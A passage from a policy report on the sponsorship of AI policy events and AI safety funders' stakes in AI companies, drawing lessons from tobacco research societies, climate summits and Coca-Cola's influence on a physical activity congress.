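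A host that wants companies to announce investments has a reason not to spend the week discussing how to restrict them. The names of the meetings fit this explanation, since Bletchley held a "safety" summit, Paris an "action" summit and New Delhi an "impact" summit. Another explanation is that the Indian meeting was the first in the Global South, and countries that do not yet have much AI may care more about getting it than about its remote dangers. Many who went to New Delhi hoped to keep the benefits of AI from going mainly to a handful of American and Chinese companies. That hope also reflects an interest, and a legitimate one for a government to have.

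Guest governments also used the summit to promote AI adoption and investment. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, announced new World Bank funding for countries to buy AI systems, as NBC News reported in *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. Britain looked for companies to sponsor its national pavilion. *Open Call for Sponsorship* offered sponsors "significant brand visibility" and a high-profile global audience. The pavilion's stated purposes included attracting AI investment and reinforcing Britain's legacy in shaping international norms on AI safety, so companies could pay to appear beside the government as it promoted both.

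Governments also run smaller expert meetings. Singapore's government held one in April 2025 that brought together researchers from Chinese and American institutions. The organisers listed the participants and their employers on the conference website, including OpenAI's head of safety systems and the chief executive of FAR.AI (SCAI, 2025). As at the Stanford boot camp, AI company employees can attend whoever pays for the event.

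### Events that AI companies run themselves

A company that holds its own symposium chooses the topics, speakers and guests, so the event cannot be independent. Examples include the symposia in Anthropic's Economic Futures programme, which deals with the effects of AI on work, and OpenAI's policy workshops. But guests know who the host is and can take that into account, so a company may gain more from part-funding a university workshop than from holding its own event.

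The larger commitment is to the research that feeds such events. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would give $200 million to support an economic framework for helping workers whom AI displaces, starting with studies of the problems that AI adoption creates. Fortune (2026) reported the announcement and quoted a critic who wanted governments to research AI's benefits and harms themselves instead of leaving it to the companies. Anthropic replied in effect that society can't prepare for the disruption unless somebody studies it. Both can be right, but if one company pays for much of the research on AI and jobs, an event organiser's panel of independent economists may consist largely of people that company has funded, even when it gives nothing to the event.

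Companies can also give money through a pooled fund, which combines contributions from several sponsors and lets a body that none of them controls decide how to spend them. The AI Safety Fund, worth more than $10 million, is an attempt at this. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI pay into it, along with foundations including McGovern and Packard. An independent administrator, Meridian Prime, runs it, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. It pays for research, not meetings, but it shows that rival developers will contribute to a shared fund.

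The main funder of a Stanford boot camp and a funder of the International Dialogues are thus also partners of the leading AI companies in another project. This tie is weak and is not evidence of influence, but an organiser who assures guests that a foundation has no links to the industry would still have to mention it.

| Forum | Funders and published sums | Sponsor's stated role | Public sponsorship policy |
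|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Summit, Paris, 2025 | French government as host; sum not stated | Host | No evidence of one |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | Indian government as host; companies sought for UK pavilion; sums not stated | Host; pavilion partners get visibility and an audience | No evidence of one |
| FAccT, 2025 | Nine funders, seven of them technology companies; packages from $10,000 to $75,000 | Contributes to a general fund, with no say over content | Yes |
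| AIES, 2026 | Google ($20,000 at list price) and IBM ($10,000 at list price) | Acknowledgement and publicity; may fund a named event or prize | Price list only |
| IASEAI | Future of Life Institute, $1.95 million | General support | No evidence of one |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Coefficient Giving, $1,167,513; Packard Foundation, $450,000 | Operating expenses and core support | No evidence of one |
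| FAR.AI events | Coefficient Giving, $6.65 million over two years | Building and coordinating the field | None on gifts from AI company staff, as of March 2026 |
| Stanford boot camp | McGovern Foundation as main funder of an earlier session; sum not stated | Main funder | Policy division said it took no corporate money |
| Anthropic and OpenAI events | The company itself; sums not stated | Host, in control of the programme | Does not apply |

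### The foundations' own interests

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimated that Coefficient gave $400 million to the field in 2025 and that the other funders on its list gave about $150 million combined. These figures are rough and count some money twice, and most of the money went to research, not events. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

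Several foundations are also interested sponsors because of their links to AI companies. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*. They can no longer profit personally from those shares, but the vehicle will have more to give away if Anthropic prospers. Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, the Associated Press reported, so a strict new AI law could change the value of such a holding within hours.

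Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which the company announced in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also took part. Tallinn now pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt and his wife Wendy pay for Schmidt Sciences, and the Center has become Macroscopic. All three organisations are on the bulletin's list of leading AI safety funders. The investors may have sold their shares since 2021, so an organiser who cares about this would have to ask whether they still own them.

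The OpenAI Foundation, the newest large funder, has the closest ties to an AI company. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and one of the company's co-founders runs the foundation's work on what it calls AI resilience. The foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, by the bulletin's estimate, and may give $250 million in 2026. An organiser who would refuse money from OpenAI has reason to be cautious about accepting it from the foundation.

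Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of advanced AI, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported the accusation and disclosed that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

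Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, rejects the idea. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said in an interview with Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He added that Coefficient didn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI, but that comment doesn't address the shares.

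Elmore's evidence is also thin. A funder might reject a campaign for a pause because it wants to protect Anthropic or because it thinks the campaign would fail, and a single refusal does not show which. Coefficient has also funded a good deal of work that could cost AI companies money, including research on how to enforce limits through the chips themselves. Its grants have not been shown to follow Anthropic's interests, but its finances give outsiders reasonable grounds to ask whether they do.

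The problem will probably grow, because much of the new money will come from people who became rich through AI. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together hold $370 billion in charitable assets. TNW, a technology news site, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Research organizations have begun to respond in different ways. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch AI, which tracks progress in the field, accepts money from the large AI labs.

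### Which risks the foundations pay to discuss

Some funders have strong opinions about AI but no shares at stake. Critics say that AI safety funding has tilted policy discussion towards distant catastrophes. In November 2025, David Sacks, an investor and adviser to President Trump, claimed that donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar, had spent $1 billion to turn the public against AI. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced the funding of hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz and Tallinn.

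As evidence of an effect, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents but only 39 percent of Americans thought the benefits of AI outweigh its harms. That gap could have many causes, including differences in press, politics and recent economic growth, so the poll is weak evidence of donors' influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the risks these donors emphasise. An Open Philanthropy spokesperson said that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Sacks has interests too, as a venture capitalist who has long wanted light regulation.

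Event organisers have a narrower concern than funders' influence on public opinion, because a closed dialogue reaches only a few dozen people and a grant can decide whether it takes place. On this point, Open Philanthropy's own account supports part of the criticism. Berger wrote in 2024 that without the foundation's AI grantees, "policymakers would have been slower to act". In 2022 the foundation had also set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of Horizon fellows, AI specialists whom the programme places in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. The same funder may therefore have paid for a dialogue and for the placements of some of the officials who later read its conclusions.

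Tuna accepts that bias and job losses deserve attention. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, however, Coefficient will reserve most of its AI money for what it considers the biggest risks, such as an autonomous system that designs a deadly pathogen. Berger argues that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument that neither markets nor a majority of voters would pay for. This is a good argument for funding research on neglected dangers, but a weaker one for funding events with officials, who answer to voters and need to hear about the harms that worry voters as well as those that worry a foundation.

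The forums partly fit the criticism. FAccT and AIES, the conferences that technology companies help fund, deal with fairness, accountability and ethics, while the events that Coefficient funds deal mostly with extreme risk. Nobody has shown that the money caused this division. Researchers who worry about extreme risk would probably apply to Coefficient, and Coefficient would probably accept them, even if it pressured no one. Whatever the cause, an official who goes to only one kind of event will hear mostly about one set of risks.

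In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving conceded that much of the field's money came from it and its main donors, and said that other funders could correct its "blind spots". It added that many of the best groups it supports want only a minority of their funding from any single source. It also argued that a policy group's funders affect how others see it, so European groups benefit from European funders and conservative groups from conservative ones.

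A longer sponsor list does not always mean more independent judgement, though, because all the sponsors may have followed the same adviser's recommendation. Coefficient advises more than 20 other donors on AI safety, and in 2025 it directed over $200 million, across all its causes, from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. Organisers who want diverse funding should ask each donor who recommended the grant.

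### How the sums compare with lobbying and election spending

Event sponsorship is a small part of what AI companies spend to influence policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the American federal government between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That is around $80,000 a day, more than FAccT's most expensive sponsorship package costs.

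Election donations are larger still. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, together with individuals such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterm elections. Its publisher, Campaign Legal Center, campaigns for stricter limits on political money. The donors had different aims. Anthropic, for example, gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation.

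Organisers have much more to fear from a quarrel than sponsors do, because sponsors are so much larger. A company would hardly notice the loss of a $75,000 package, but a conference that lost the money might have to cut travel grants for students. Small payments can matter too, as the $10,000 contributions to the Manne courses suggest.

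## Deciding whose money to accept

When an interested sponsor offers money, an organiser can refuse it, limit how much of the budget any one sponsor pays, put it into a pooled fund, or accept it and say so publicly. Many organisers combine these. FAccT, for example, puts company money into a general fund, publishes the companies' names and may turn a sponsor away. Refusal has the longest record, because smoking researchers have turned down tobacco money for decades.

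### How tobacco research came to refuse

The model for refusing money is the World Health Organization (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that came into force in 2005. It had 183 parties in March 2026, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines* (2026). The United States has signed but not ratified it.

Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013) bases its advice on a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health. If the conflict is irreconcilable, officials have nothing to negotiate with the companies and little reason to meet them. Under the guidelines, officials should meet the companies only when regulation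 strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should keep company employees off any committee that sets health policy. Public bodies should take no gifts, services or contributions from the industry, even for education.

Article 13 covers promotion, including sponsorship, which the treaty defines as any contribution to an event, activity or person that aims to promote tobacco or is likely to do so. Under WHO's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024), this includes gifts to good causes and contributions that are not publicly acknowledged. The ban is broad because companies that lose one form of promotion tend to move their budgets to another. It still allows legitimate academic expression and political commentary, so a tobacco company's scientist may still be able to present a paper at a conference that the company is barred from funding.

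Both sets of guidelines are addressed to governments, so a private think tank can ignore them. A public university has less freedom, since the Article 5.3 guidelines also cover public and "semi/quasi-public" institutions. *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* notes that even governments follow the treaty unevenly.

Some professional associations have written exclusion rules. The Public Health Association of Australia refuses money from the food industry as well as from tobacco. Wood and colleagues quote its protocol, which rules out sponsors whose profits depend even partly on products that "when used as intended can be problematic or harmful to public health". The British directors of public health instead list excluded sectors in ADPH's *Ethical Collaboration and Sponsorship Policy* (2024), including tobacco, alcohol, gambling, weapons and fossil fuels. A list is easier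 to apply, but somebody has to update it when a new industry appears. The Australian wording can already cover such an industry, though whether it does is more open to dispute.

The Union, an international body that works on tuberculosis and lung disease, accepts some corporate money but limits who can give it and what it can sponsor. Its *Corporate Relations Policy* (2020) bars money from tobacco and arms companies. It also bars corporate sponsorship of the opening ceremony and plenary sessions at its conference, where a company would gain the most prestige.

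### What exclusion cost one research society

The Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco (SRNT) excluded the tobacco industry in stages. In 2010 it barred tobacco company employees from membership. By 2017 it had stopped them from reviewing papers and conference abstracts, and in 2021 it barred them from its annual conference. In 2024 it stopped accepting industry-funded research for its conference or journal (SRNT, 2025). SRNT also takes no tobacco industry money and does not knowingly invest its reserves in ways that would benefit the industry.

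The society's 2021 decision to ban tobacco company staff from its conference followed complaints that they had been disrespectful to speakers during question sessions and had attended members-only meetings, according to City AM's *Tobacco staff banned from global smoking research conference for ‘unprofessional’ behaviour*. In a letter excerpted in Tobacco Reporter's *SRNT Urged to Undo Industry Exclusion*, British American Tobacco asked the board to reverse the ban, arguing that it shared the society's commitment to open, peer-reviewed science. The society's Racial Equity Task Force recommended the 2024 ban because of the industry's long history of targeting racial minorities in its marketing. Neither decision was based on a finding that industry papers had distorted the programme, so the society's history is poor evidence that excluding industry protects the science.

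The 2024 ban is better evidence about what a society gives up by excluding industry-funded work. This society had very little left to give up, because before the ban such work made up no more than two or three of the 120 or so articles in the journal each year, and fewer than 10 of over 1,200 conference posters.

Deciding who belonged to the industry was harder. SRNT counts public relations firms, law firms and advocacy groups that work for tobacco companies, along with any private foundation that has ever received money from a manufacturer. It doesn't count a company whose nicotine products contain no tobacco leaf, unless a tobacco company owns it. In SRNT's *Facilitated Discussion 1 Report* (2025), members who wanted a stricter rule said these companies were doing essentially the same thing as tobacco companies, and that the society should treat consultants like employees. Other members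 disagreed, and the board has left the matter open.

The quarrel also hurt students and early-career researchers, who had no part in making the rules. They asked to speak to an outside facilitator without board members or staff present, because they feared that saying the wrong thing would harm their careers. They also did not know whom they could safely ask about jobs outside universities. Industry bans were only one cause of the quarrel, alongside disputes over health equity and whether smokers should switch to less harmful products, but an organiser planning a similar rule should expect some of the same problems.

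### Companies that attend without sponsoring

Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues (2023), in *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, studied how tobacco companies now take part in scientific events. They started with the conferences that British American Tobacco and Philip Morris International listed on their own websites and excluded events that the industry ran itself, which left 213 events between April 2012 and September 2021. They then searched the events' websites for the names of sponsors, exhibitors and committee members, but many organisers had not published this information.

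| Form of involvement | Events with information | Events where either company was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Poster | 213 | 118 (55%) |
| Talk | 213 | 65 (31%) |
| Sponsorship | 88 | 9 (10%) |
| Exhibition stand | 51 | 3 (6%) |
| Organising committee | 48 | 1 (2%) |

The figures don't show whether exclusion policies stopped the money and led companies to find another way in. Matthes and colleagues did not check which organisers had rules about sponsors, so they could not compare events with and without them. Their sample also included only events that a company had attended, so it would miss any conference that kept the industry out entirely. The sponsorship figure may be low simply because a company that can present a poster for little more than a registration fee sees no need to sponsor. The only sponsorship level they could find was between $5,000 and $9,999, at a toxicology meeting in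 2020.

The true figures are probably higher, because the companies chose what to list. One conference named Philip Morris's Japanese arm as a sponsor although Philip Morris had not listed the event. The study also left out scientists and organisations that the companies fund.

Going by the table, a ban on sponsorship alone would have left most of the recorded involvement untouched. Philip Morris listed posters among its "tools" for scientific engagement in a 2014 briefing. Only 11 of the 213 events were about tobacco or nicotine, while 60 were about toxicology and 25 about medicine, so the companies appeared mostly in fields where organisers had less reason to be wary. For AI, the equivalent might be a conference on labour economics or public administration whose organisers have never thought of an AI company as an interested party.

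This kind of influence also predates the sponsorship bans. In 1987 Japan Tobacco had about 40 scientists present supposedly neutral papers at a world conference on smoking and health to "change the very nature and tone" of the meeting. The conference has excluded the industry since 1990, but tobacco companies then tried to undermine a later meeting in Argentina with a media campaign.

### The panel that needed Philip Morris

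Neutral funding does not keep out a company with a stake in the outcome if the company has something else to offer. In 1999 the US Food and Drug Administration paid the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government, to work out how to assess tobacco products that might be less harmful. The institute chose twelve experts and excluded industry scientists.

In their study of this panel, Tan, Kyriss and Glantz use company files to reconstruct what Philip Morris did next. Its lawyers telephoned the study director and learned that the panel expected to hear evidence from industry. They also noted that the conflict-of-interest rules did not apply to the outside reviewers of the draft. A consulting firm suggested that Philip Morris either approach the panel directly or get a renowned scientific organisation to set up a parallel panel, which would later bring the company into the discussion.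 The company wrote directly to the institute, saying that the panel did not clearly include scientists with in-depth knowledge of cigarettes, and offered its own.

The offer worked, and in January 2000 the institute invited Philip Morris and two competitors to share information. Philip Morris selected six speakers and had its lawyers vet their presentations. The institute then sent twelve written questions to four companies. When the report appeared, a Philip Morris vice-president wrote that the report's principles "appear to track so well with our position". The panel had recommended testing in stages, much as the company had proposed, although it set tougher initial tests. It went against the companies on other points, such as finding no evidence for a safe level of tobacco exposure, and it might have reached the same conclusions without their input.

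A few months before publication, Philip Morris also invited nine members of the panel to apply for its research grants, which no rule about who paid for the panel would have prevented.

Because the institute made the companies' submissions public, John Slade, a doctor who specialised in addiction, obtained them and sent the panel a point-by-point rebuttal. The institute heard from the companies again for its 2012 report on the subject, but it presented their evidence alongside a long account of the industry's record of deception.

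### How climate summits choose sponsors

The United Nations climate summits, known as COPs, choose sponsors on a much larger scale. The host government usually looks for companies to share the cost, and these have often included fossil fuel companies. Spain and Chile drew harsh criticism for accepting the energy companies Repsol and Endesa as sponsors of COP25 in 2019, according to edie's *UK Government starts search for corporate COP26 sponsors*.

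Britain hosted the next summit, COP26, in Glasgow in 2021, at an estimated cost of €275 million (Euronews' *COP26 may refuse sponsorship from big polluters* (2020)). It set conditions for sponsors instead of naming industries to exclude. Its official guidance asked them for a commitment to net zero emissions by 2050 or earlier and a credible short-term plan. As an example, it gave the kind of targets checked by the Science Based Targets initiative, which compares companies' plans with climate science.

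The government turned down BP and Shell as COP26 sponsors, although on paper an oil company could have qualified. Climate Home News' *Big oil need not apply* noted that both had promised net zero in their own operations by 2050 or sooner, relying heavily on carbon offsets and on technology to capture emissions. According to *Oil firms ruled 'not appropriate' for official COP26 role*, by the campaign group Culture Unstained, officials found the companies' commitments insufficient and later said they were "not looking for fossil fuel companies as sponsors". The decision therefore depended on officials' discretion as well as the published criteria.

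Criteria like these have an advantage over a list of banned industries because they follow from the event's purpose and show a company what it would have to change. But companies can meet them with promises that are easy to make. The *COP26 climate criteria sponsors and partners due diligence form* (2021) let applicants say that they had committed to targets without having set them, and asked those who had done neither whether they would be willing to by November 2021. The UK government announced in *Sky to sponsor the COP26 summit in Glasgow* that every sponsor had committed to the initiative. A sponsor that passes such a test also gains a kind of certification, which may be worth more to it than having its logo displayed at the event.

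Refusing oil money did not keep the oil industry out of the summit. Global Witness, another campaign group, counted 503 people with links to fossil fuel interests on the list of participants. The refusal also did not bind later hosts. After COP29 in Azerbaijan, the Climate Home News opinion article *Here's how we take back control of COP* proposed requiring the UN climate secretariat's approval for each host's partners. Britain has kept its own standard. Its *Open Call for Sponsorship* for the British pavilion at COP31, the 2026 summit, requires sponsors to commit to net zero and publish a plan for reaching it.

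An AI summit could copy this method by requiring sponsors, for instance, to have published their safety policies or let outsiders test their models. But the climate criteria relied on a target that governments had already agreed and a body that checks companies against it. AI has no equally accepted standard, so the organiser would have to write one, probably while the event itself was debating what the standard should be.

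### Technology conferences and their critics

Organisers of technology conferences have mostly refused sponsors one at a time, under pressure from people in their own field. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, is the clearest case. In 2018 academics published an open letter objecting to its sponsorship of the Amsterdam Privacy Conference. Bloomberg reported in June 2019 that the Privacy Law Scholars Conference in Berkeley had dropped the company after scholars complained about its work for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

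FAccT made a similar decision about Google. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader. VentureBeat reported the following month that FAccT had suspended Google's sponsorship of that year's conference, where Gebru's paper was about to appear. The organisers planned to revise their sponsorship policy afterwards. In 2025 Google was again a funder, through Google DeepMind.

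The objectors in these disputes did not need to show that the sponsor had altered the programme, because they objected to the company's conduct and to letting it benefit from the reputation of a field that studies privacy or fairness. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing a sponsor, but they are separate from independence. After an organiser drops a sponsor for its conduct, the remaining sponsors may still influence the programme. A good firewall may also prevent an unpopular sponsor from influencing it.

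These cases also show why it is easier to agree in advance who will decide on sponsors, on what grounds, and whether the event can return a contribution. Without a written rule, an organiser has to judge a named company in public, perhaps after spending its money.

### Limiting each sponsor's share

A cap on each sponsor's share of the funding is meant to stop an event from depending on one sponsor. The Thoracic Society of Australia and New Zealand sets no cap in its sponsorship policy, but it looks for several companies to sponsor each annual meeting. It gives them a copy of the policy and takes no money unless it keeps complete control of the programme.

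Suppose a workshop costs $100,000 and no sponsor may pay more than 20 percent. Five AI companies could each give $20,000, and the industry would still have paid for everything. The cap would protect the organiser if it quarrelled with one company, but not if it opposed a position they all shared. Rival drug companies disagree about which drug doctors should prescribe, but probably agree about price controls. Similarly, AI developers disagree about how strictly to regulate the most powerful models, but any of them might prefer narrower legal liability for harm.

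A second limit, on the total from companies in the same industry, deals with this. If AI companies together may give no more than 40 percent, the workshop must raise $60,000 elsewhere before it can accept $40,000 from them. The right limit depends on how much funding the organiser can afford to lose. If the event could still go ahead without any AI company's money, perhaps in a smaller room, the organiser has less reason to try to anticipate what those companies want. The calculation should include donated staff time, premises and computing as well as cash, because a sponsor could otherwise avoid the limit by giving those instead.

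No study appears to have compared events that cap funding with those that don't, so the case for caps rests on this reasoning. FAccT is far from limiting the industry's combined funding, since seven of its nine funders in 2025 were technology companies. But it also charges registration fees, and outsiders can't tell how much it depends on those seven without seeing its full budget.

### Pooling the money

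In a pooled fund, a sponsor cannot choose what its contribution pays for. A well-known example is the Health Effects Institute in Boston, which funds research on air pollution. Since 1980 it has received roughly half of its core funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and half from the motor industry. Independent scientists choose the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results.

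Its hardest test came in the 1990s. Two large studies had linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, and industry critics attacked them when the agency proposed stricter limits. The institute commissioned a reanalysis from a team led by Daniel Krewski, which largely confirmed the original findings in 2000. Carmakers had helped pay for evidence that strengthened the case for regulating exhaust fumes. This is only one case, and the institute mainly funds research rather than events, but it shows that an industry can keep funding a body that reaches conclusions it may not like, at least when a regulator pays the other half.

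One workshop could hardly support such a structure, with its permanent staff and two committees. But a university that runs many policy events could collect contributions over several years and let people with no tie to the donors allocate them. Rival AI developers already contribute to a fund of this kind, the AI Safety Fund. But a fund that held only developers' money would have the same weakness as a cap on each company's contribution, because no contributor would be paying for work on the questions that all developers prefer to avoid.

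Medical device makers have tried a weaker version of pooled funding. Since January 2018, members of MedTech Europe, their European trade association, have no longer paid directly for doctors to attend conferences run by other organisations. A company may still give an educational grant to a hospital or medical society, which then decides who goes. This stops the company from rewarding a particular surgeon with a trip, but it can still choose which hospital or conference to support, a choice that a full pool would remove.

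### Accepting it openly

Disclosure is the least expensive policy and excludes no sponsor. Naming the sponsor, the sum and the conditions lets guests and readers allow for possible bias, but it does not prevent sponsors from influencing the programme during planning. Coca-Cola was publicly known as a sponsor of the Rio congress when the company's vice-president and the congress chairman agreed on a session. Organisers who refuse, cap or pool some funding still need to disclose what they accept, so disclosure is better treated as a minimum than as an alternative to those measures.

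### Whether AI developers should be treated like tobacco companies

Organizers who want to exclude frontier AI developers from policy events can follow the tobacco model. In its mild form, they refuse the developers' sponsorship, and in the form SRNT adopted, they also refuse the developers' employees and the research they fund. The argument for exclusion depends on several claims, some much stronger than others.

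Developers stand to gain or lose from AI rules, but so do governments that want AI investment and foundations that hold AI shares. That stake alone cannot justify excluding developers as sponsors.

Another part of the tobacco argument is that the conflict of interest is irreconcilable. Cigarettes harm people who use them exactly as the maker intends, so a successful tobacco policy means fewer customers. Most governments, however, want AI policy to increase the use of AI while reducing its harm. A developer's interests conflict with the public's on some rules, such as who pays for safety tests or who is liable for an accident, but align on others, since a developer also loses business if people do not trust its products. People who campaign to halt advanced AI because they expect a catastrophe think policy should stop the product itself, so in their view the analogy holds. An organiser who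 excludes developers on the grounds that the conflict is irreconcilable is therefore taking a side on a question that the event may exist to discuss.

Tobacco companies also lost their place because of their conduct. In 2006 an American federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that they had run a 50-year scheme to defraud the public. No court has made a comparable finding about AI developers, but nobody has opened their files either. According to Matthes and colleagues, by the 1950s tobacco companies had identified conferences as places to manufacture controversy, some forty years before litigation exposed their plans. An organiser who waits for the same standard of proof could act decades too late. Still, suspicion that a company might be hiding something is a reason for safeguards against any powerful sponsor, not only AI developers.

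Finally, the argument for exclusion holds only if exclusion works better than caps, pools and firewalls. Unlike a firewall, refusing the money removes the temptation to please a sponsor. But nobody has compared events that refuse industry money with similar events that accept it under strict rules.

Opponents of exclusion rightly point out that developers know things nobody else does, such as how they trained a model and what went wrong in testing before its release. A workshop on AI rules that heard from no developer could easily recommend something unworkable. But Philip Morris used the same argument in 1999, and it supplied its knowledge on its own terms. When the panel asked for an unpublished study that one of the company's scientists had presented, Philip Morris withheld it, reasoning that the paper might change a good deal if a journal rejected it. The need for knowledge justifies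 inviting a developer's engineers to give evidence, but not taking the developer's money. An organiser can put questions in writing, publish the answers, and let critics respond as Slade did.

AI events would lose far more than SRNT did if they excluded developers' staff as well as their money. Many leading AI researchers work for developers, whereas tobacco companies had almost disappeared from SRNT's programme before the last ban.

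Another argument for accepting developers' money is that some events would close without it. For a large conference, this is a serious risk. Wood and colleagues suggest online meetings and more government funding as ways to fill the gap, but an online meeting loses much of the informal contact, and a government grant may not arrive. The risk is much smaller for a closed dialogue or a short course, because one or two other funders could cover the cost. Sponsors' influence also matters most at these events, because they reach officials most directly.

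The hardest objection to answer is that other funders have stakes too. A rule as broad as SRNT's, which covers any foundation that has received a manufacturer's money, would exclude the OpenAI Foundation as well as OpenAI. Applied strictly, it might also exclude philanthropists whose fortunes include shares in developers, leaving mainly governments and foundations without such holdings, which have their own aims. Every sponsor has opinions, but an organiser can usually find one whose income does not depend on the rule being discussed at the event.

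Organizers should probably decide whose money to refuse based on the event's subject instead of the sponsor's industry. A course for the staff of a new AI regulator should take nothing from the companies they will regulate, just as officials who regulate tobacco should accept no gifts from cigarette makers. A large academic conference, where a few sessions in a hundred touch on regulation, can reasonably take the same companies' money into a general fund, with a limit on the industry's total. A university workshop on AI rules falls between these cases, and its organizers will need to settle the terms before they accept anything.

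## Agreeing terms with the sponsor and setting the agenda

Once an organiser has accepted a sponsor's money, the two sides have to agree on what the sponsor gets in return. A logo on the website does not reduce the event's independence, but many agreements also give the sponsor part of the programme.

The clearest case is an earmarked session, which exists because a sponsor pays for it. At the periodontology congress where companies sponsored 30 of the 74 main lectures, a main lecture typically lasted 90 minutes and had about three speakers. Naming rights attach the sponsor's name to a prize, a lecture or a reception. They can also add a topic to the agenda, since a prize for the best use of AI in public services will attract papers on that subject. A satellite symposium is a session that the sponsor runs alongside the main event for much the same audience, and guests may not realise that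 it is separate from the organiser's programme.

Sponsors also suggest topics in conversation, and the agreement doesn't record these suggestions. The process is rarely visible, but the physical activity congress is an exception.

### The Coca-Cola emails

In 2015 and 2016, US Right to Know, a group that investigates the food industry, made the records requests behind the Coca-Cola study. Gary Ruskin of US Right to Know and a colleague searched the 36,931 pages by hand and found seven documents that mentioned the congress. Wood and colleagues analysed the five that were email exchanges between the company and researchers. Rhona Applebaum, the Coca-Cola vice-president, took part in all five.

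In February 2012 Applebaum encouraged two professors whose work the company had funded to submit talks to that year's congress in Sydney, one on behaviour change and the other on energy balance. Both spoke on those subjects, the second in a session that Coca-Cola sponsored. In November she circulated the memo of talking points that denied any involvement in the agenda. By the memo's own account, Coca-Cola chose the speakers for the symposia it hosted alongside such events, inviting the experts and paying their expenses, but it had no "role in their choice of topics".

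In October 2013, Applebaum asked three funded researchers for ideas for the next congress, in Rio. She wondered whether studies of body weight and mortality were biased because they ignored physical activity, and added, "Why not a session addressing this specific point(s)". She also proposed a workshop to promote Exercise is Medicine, a partnership that Coca-Cola had helped found.

Two weeks later Pedro Hallal, the congress chairman, emailed Peter Katzmarzyk, who co-led the childhood obesity study, about the session that Hallal and Applebaum had agreed on by phone. He suggested that Katzmarzyk and Applebaum think of four or five speakers, with ten minutes each. Applebaum replied, "We will help with the travel… so full speed ahead". The sponsor now had a session on research it was funding, a say in choosing the speakers and a way to pay for their travel.

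The last exchange dates from June 2014, after the researcher Hérick de Sá wrote in The Lancet criticising the company's presence in Rio. Applebaum called him a "miscreant" and noted that Coca-Cola had been a major sponsor since the congress began ten years earlier.

Some of these emails are stronger evidence than others. The one from Hallal records a deal. Those from 2012 contradict the memo's claim about topics, but they went to researchers, who then had to get their talks accepted. The emails do not show how the organisers judged the talks, and the professors might have proposed the same subjects unprompted. Wood and colleagues write that Coca-Cola selected topics, which is too strong a claim about Sydney. They also see significance in the title of a Rio symposium on partnerships with industry, which included the phrase "elephant still in the room", because Applebaum had used the same expression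 in an email. This proves little, because the expression is a common idiom.

### Changing the subject without saying anything false

Exercise is good for people, and a study of how active children are may be sound. The programme could suit a soft drinks company even if every speaker in Rio told the truth, because a health official might come home thinking about sports grounds and school timetables, having heard little about sugar. One abstract accepted for the congress, co-written by a professor whom Coca-Cola had funded, explicitly compared exercise with diet and concluded that burning more energy mattered more for keeping weight down than eating less.

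Food companies' research funding has a similar slant. In a study of industry-sponsored projects described in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, 40 percent concerned lack of physical activity and 10 percent highly processed food. Drug companies do the reverse and draw attention to a problem that their product treats. According to *Off-Label Promotion, On-Target Sales*, a message that doctors are missing a certain disease can help a company's sales even if no speaker mentions the drug.

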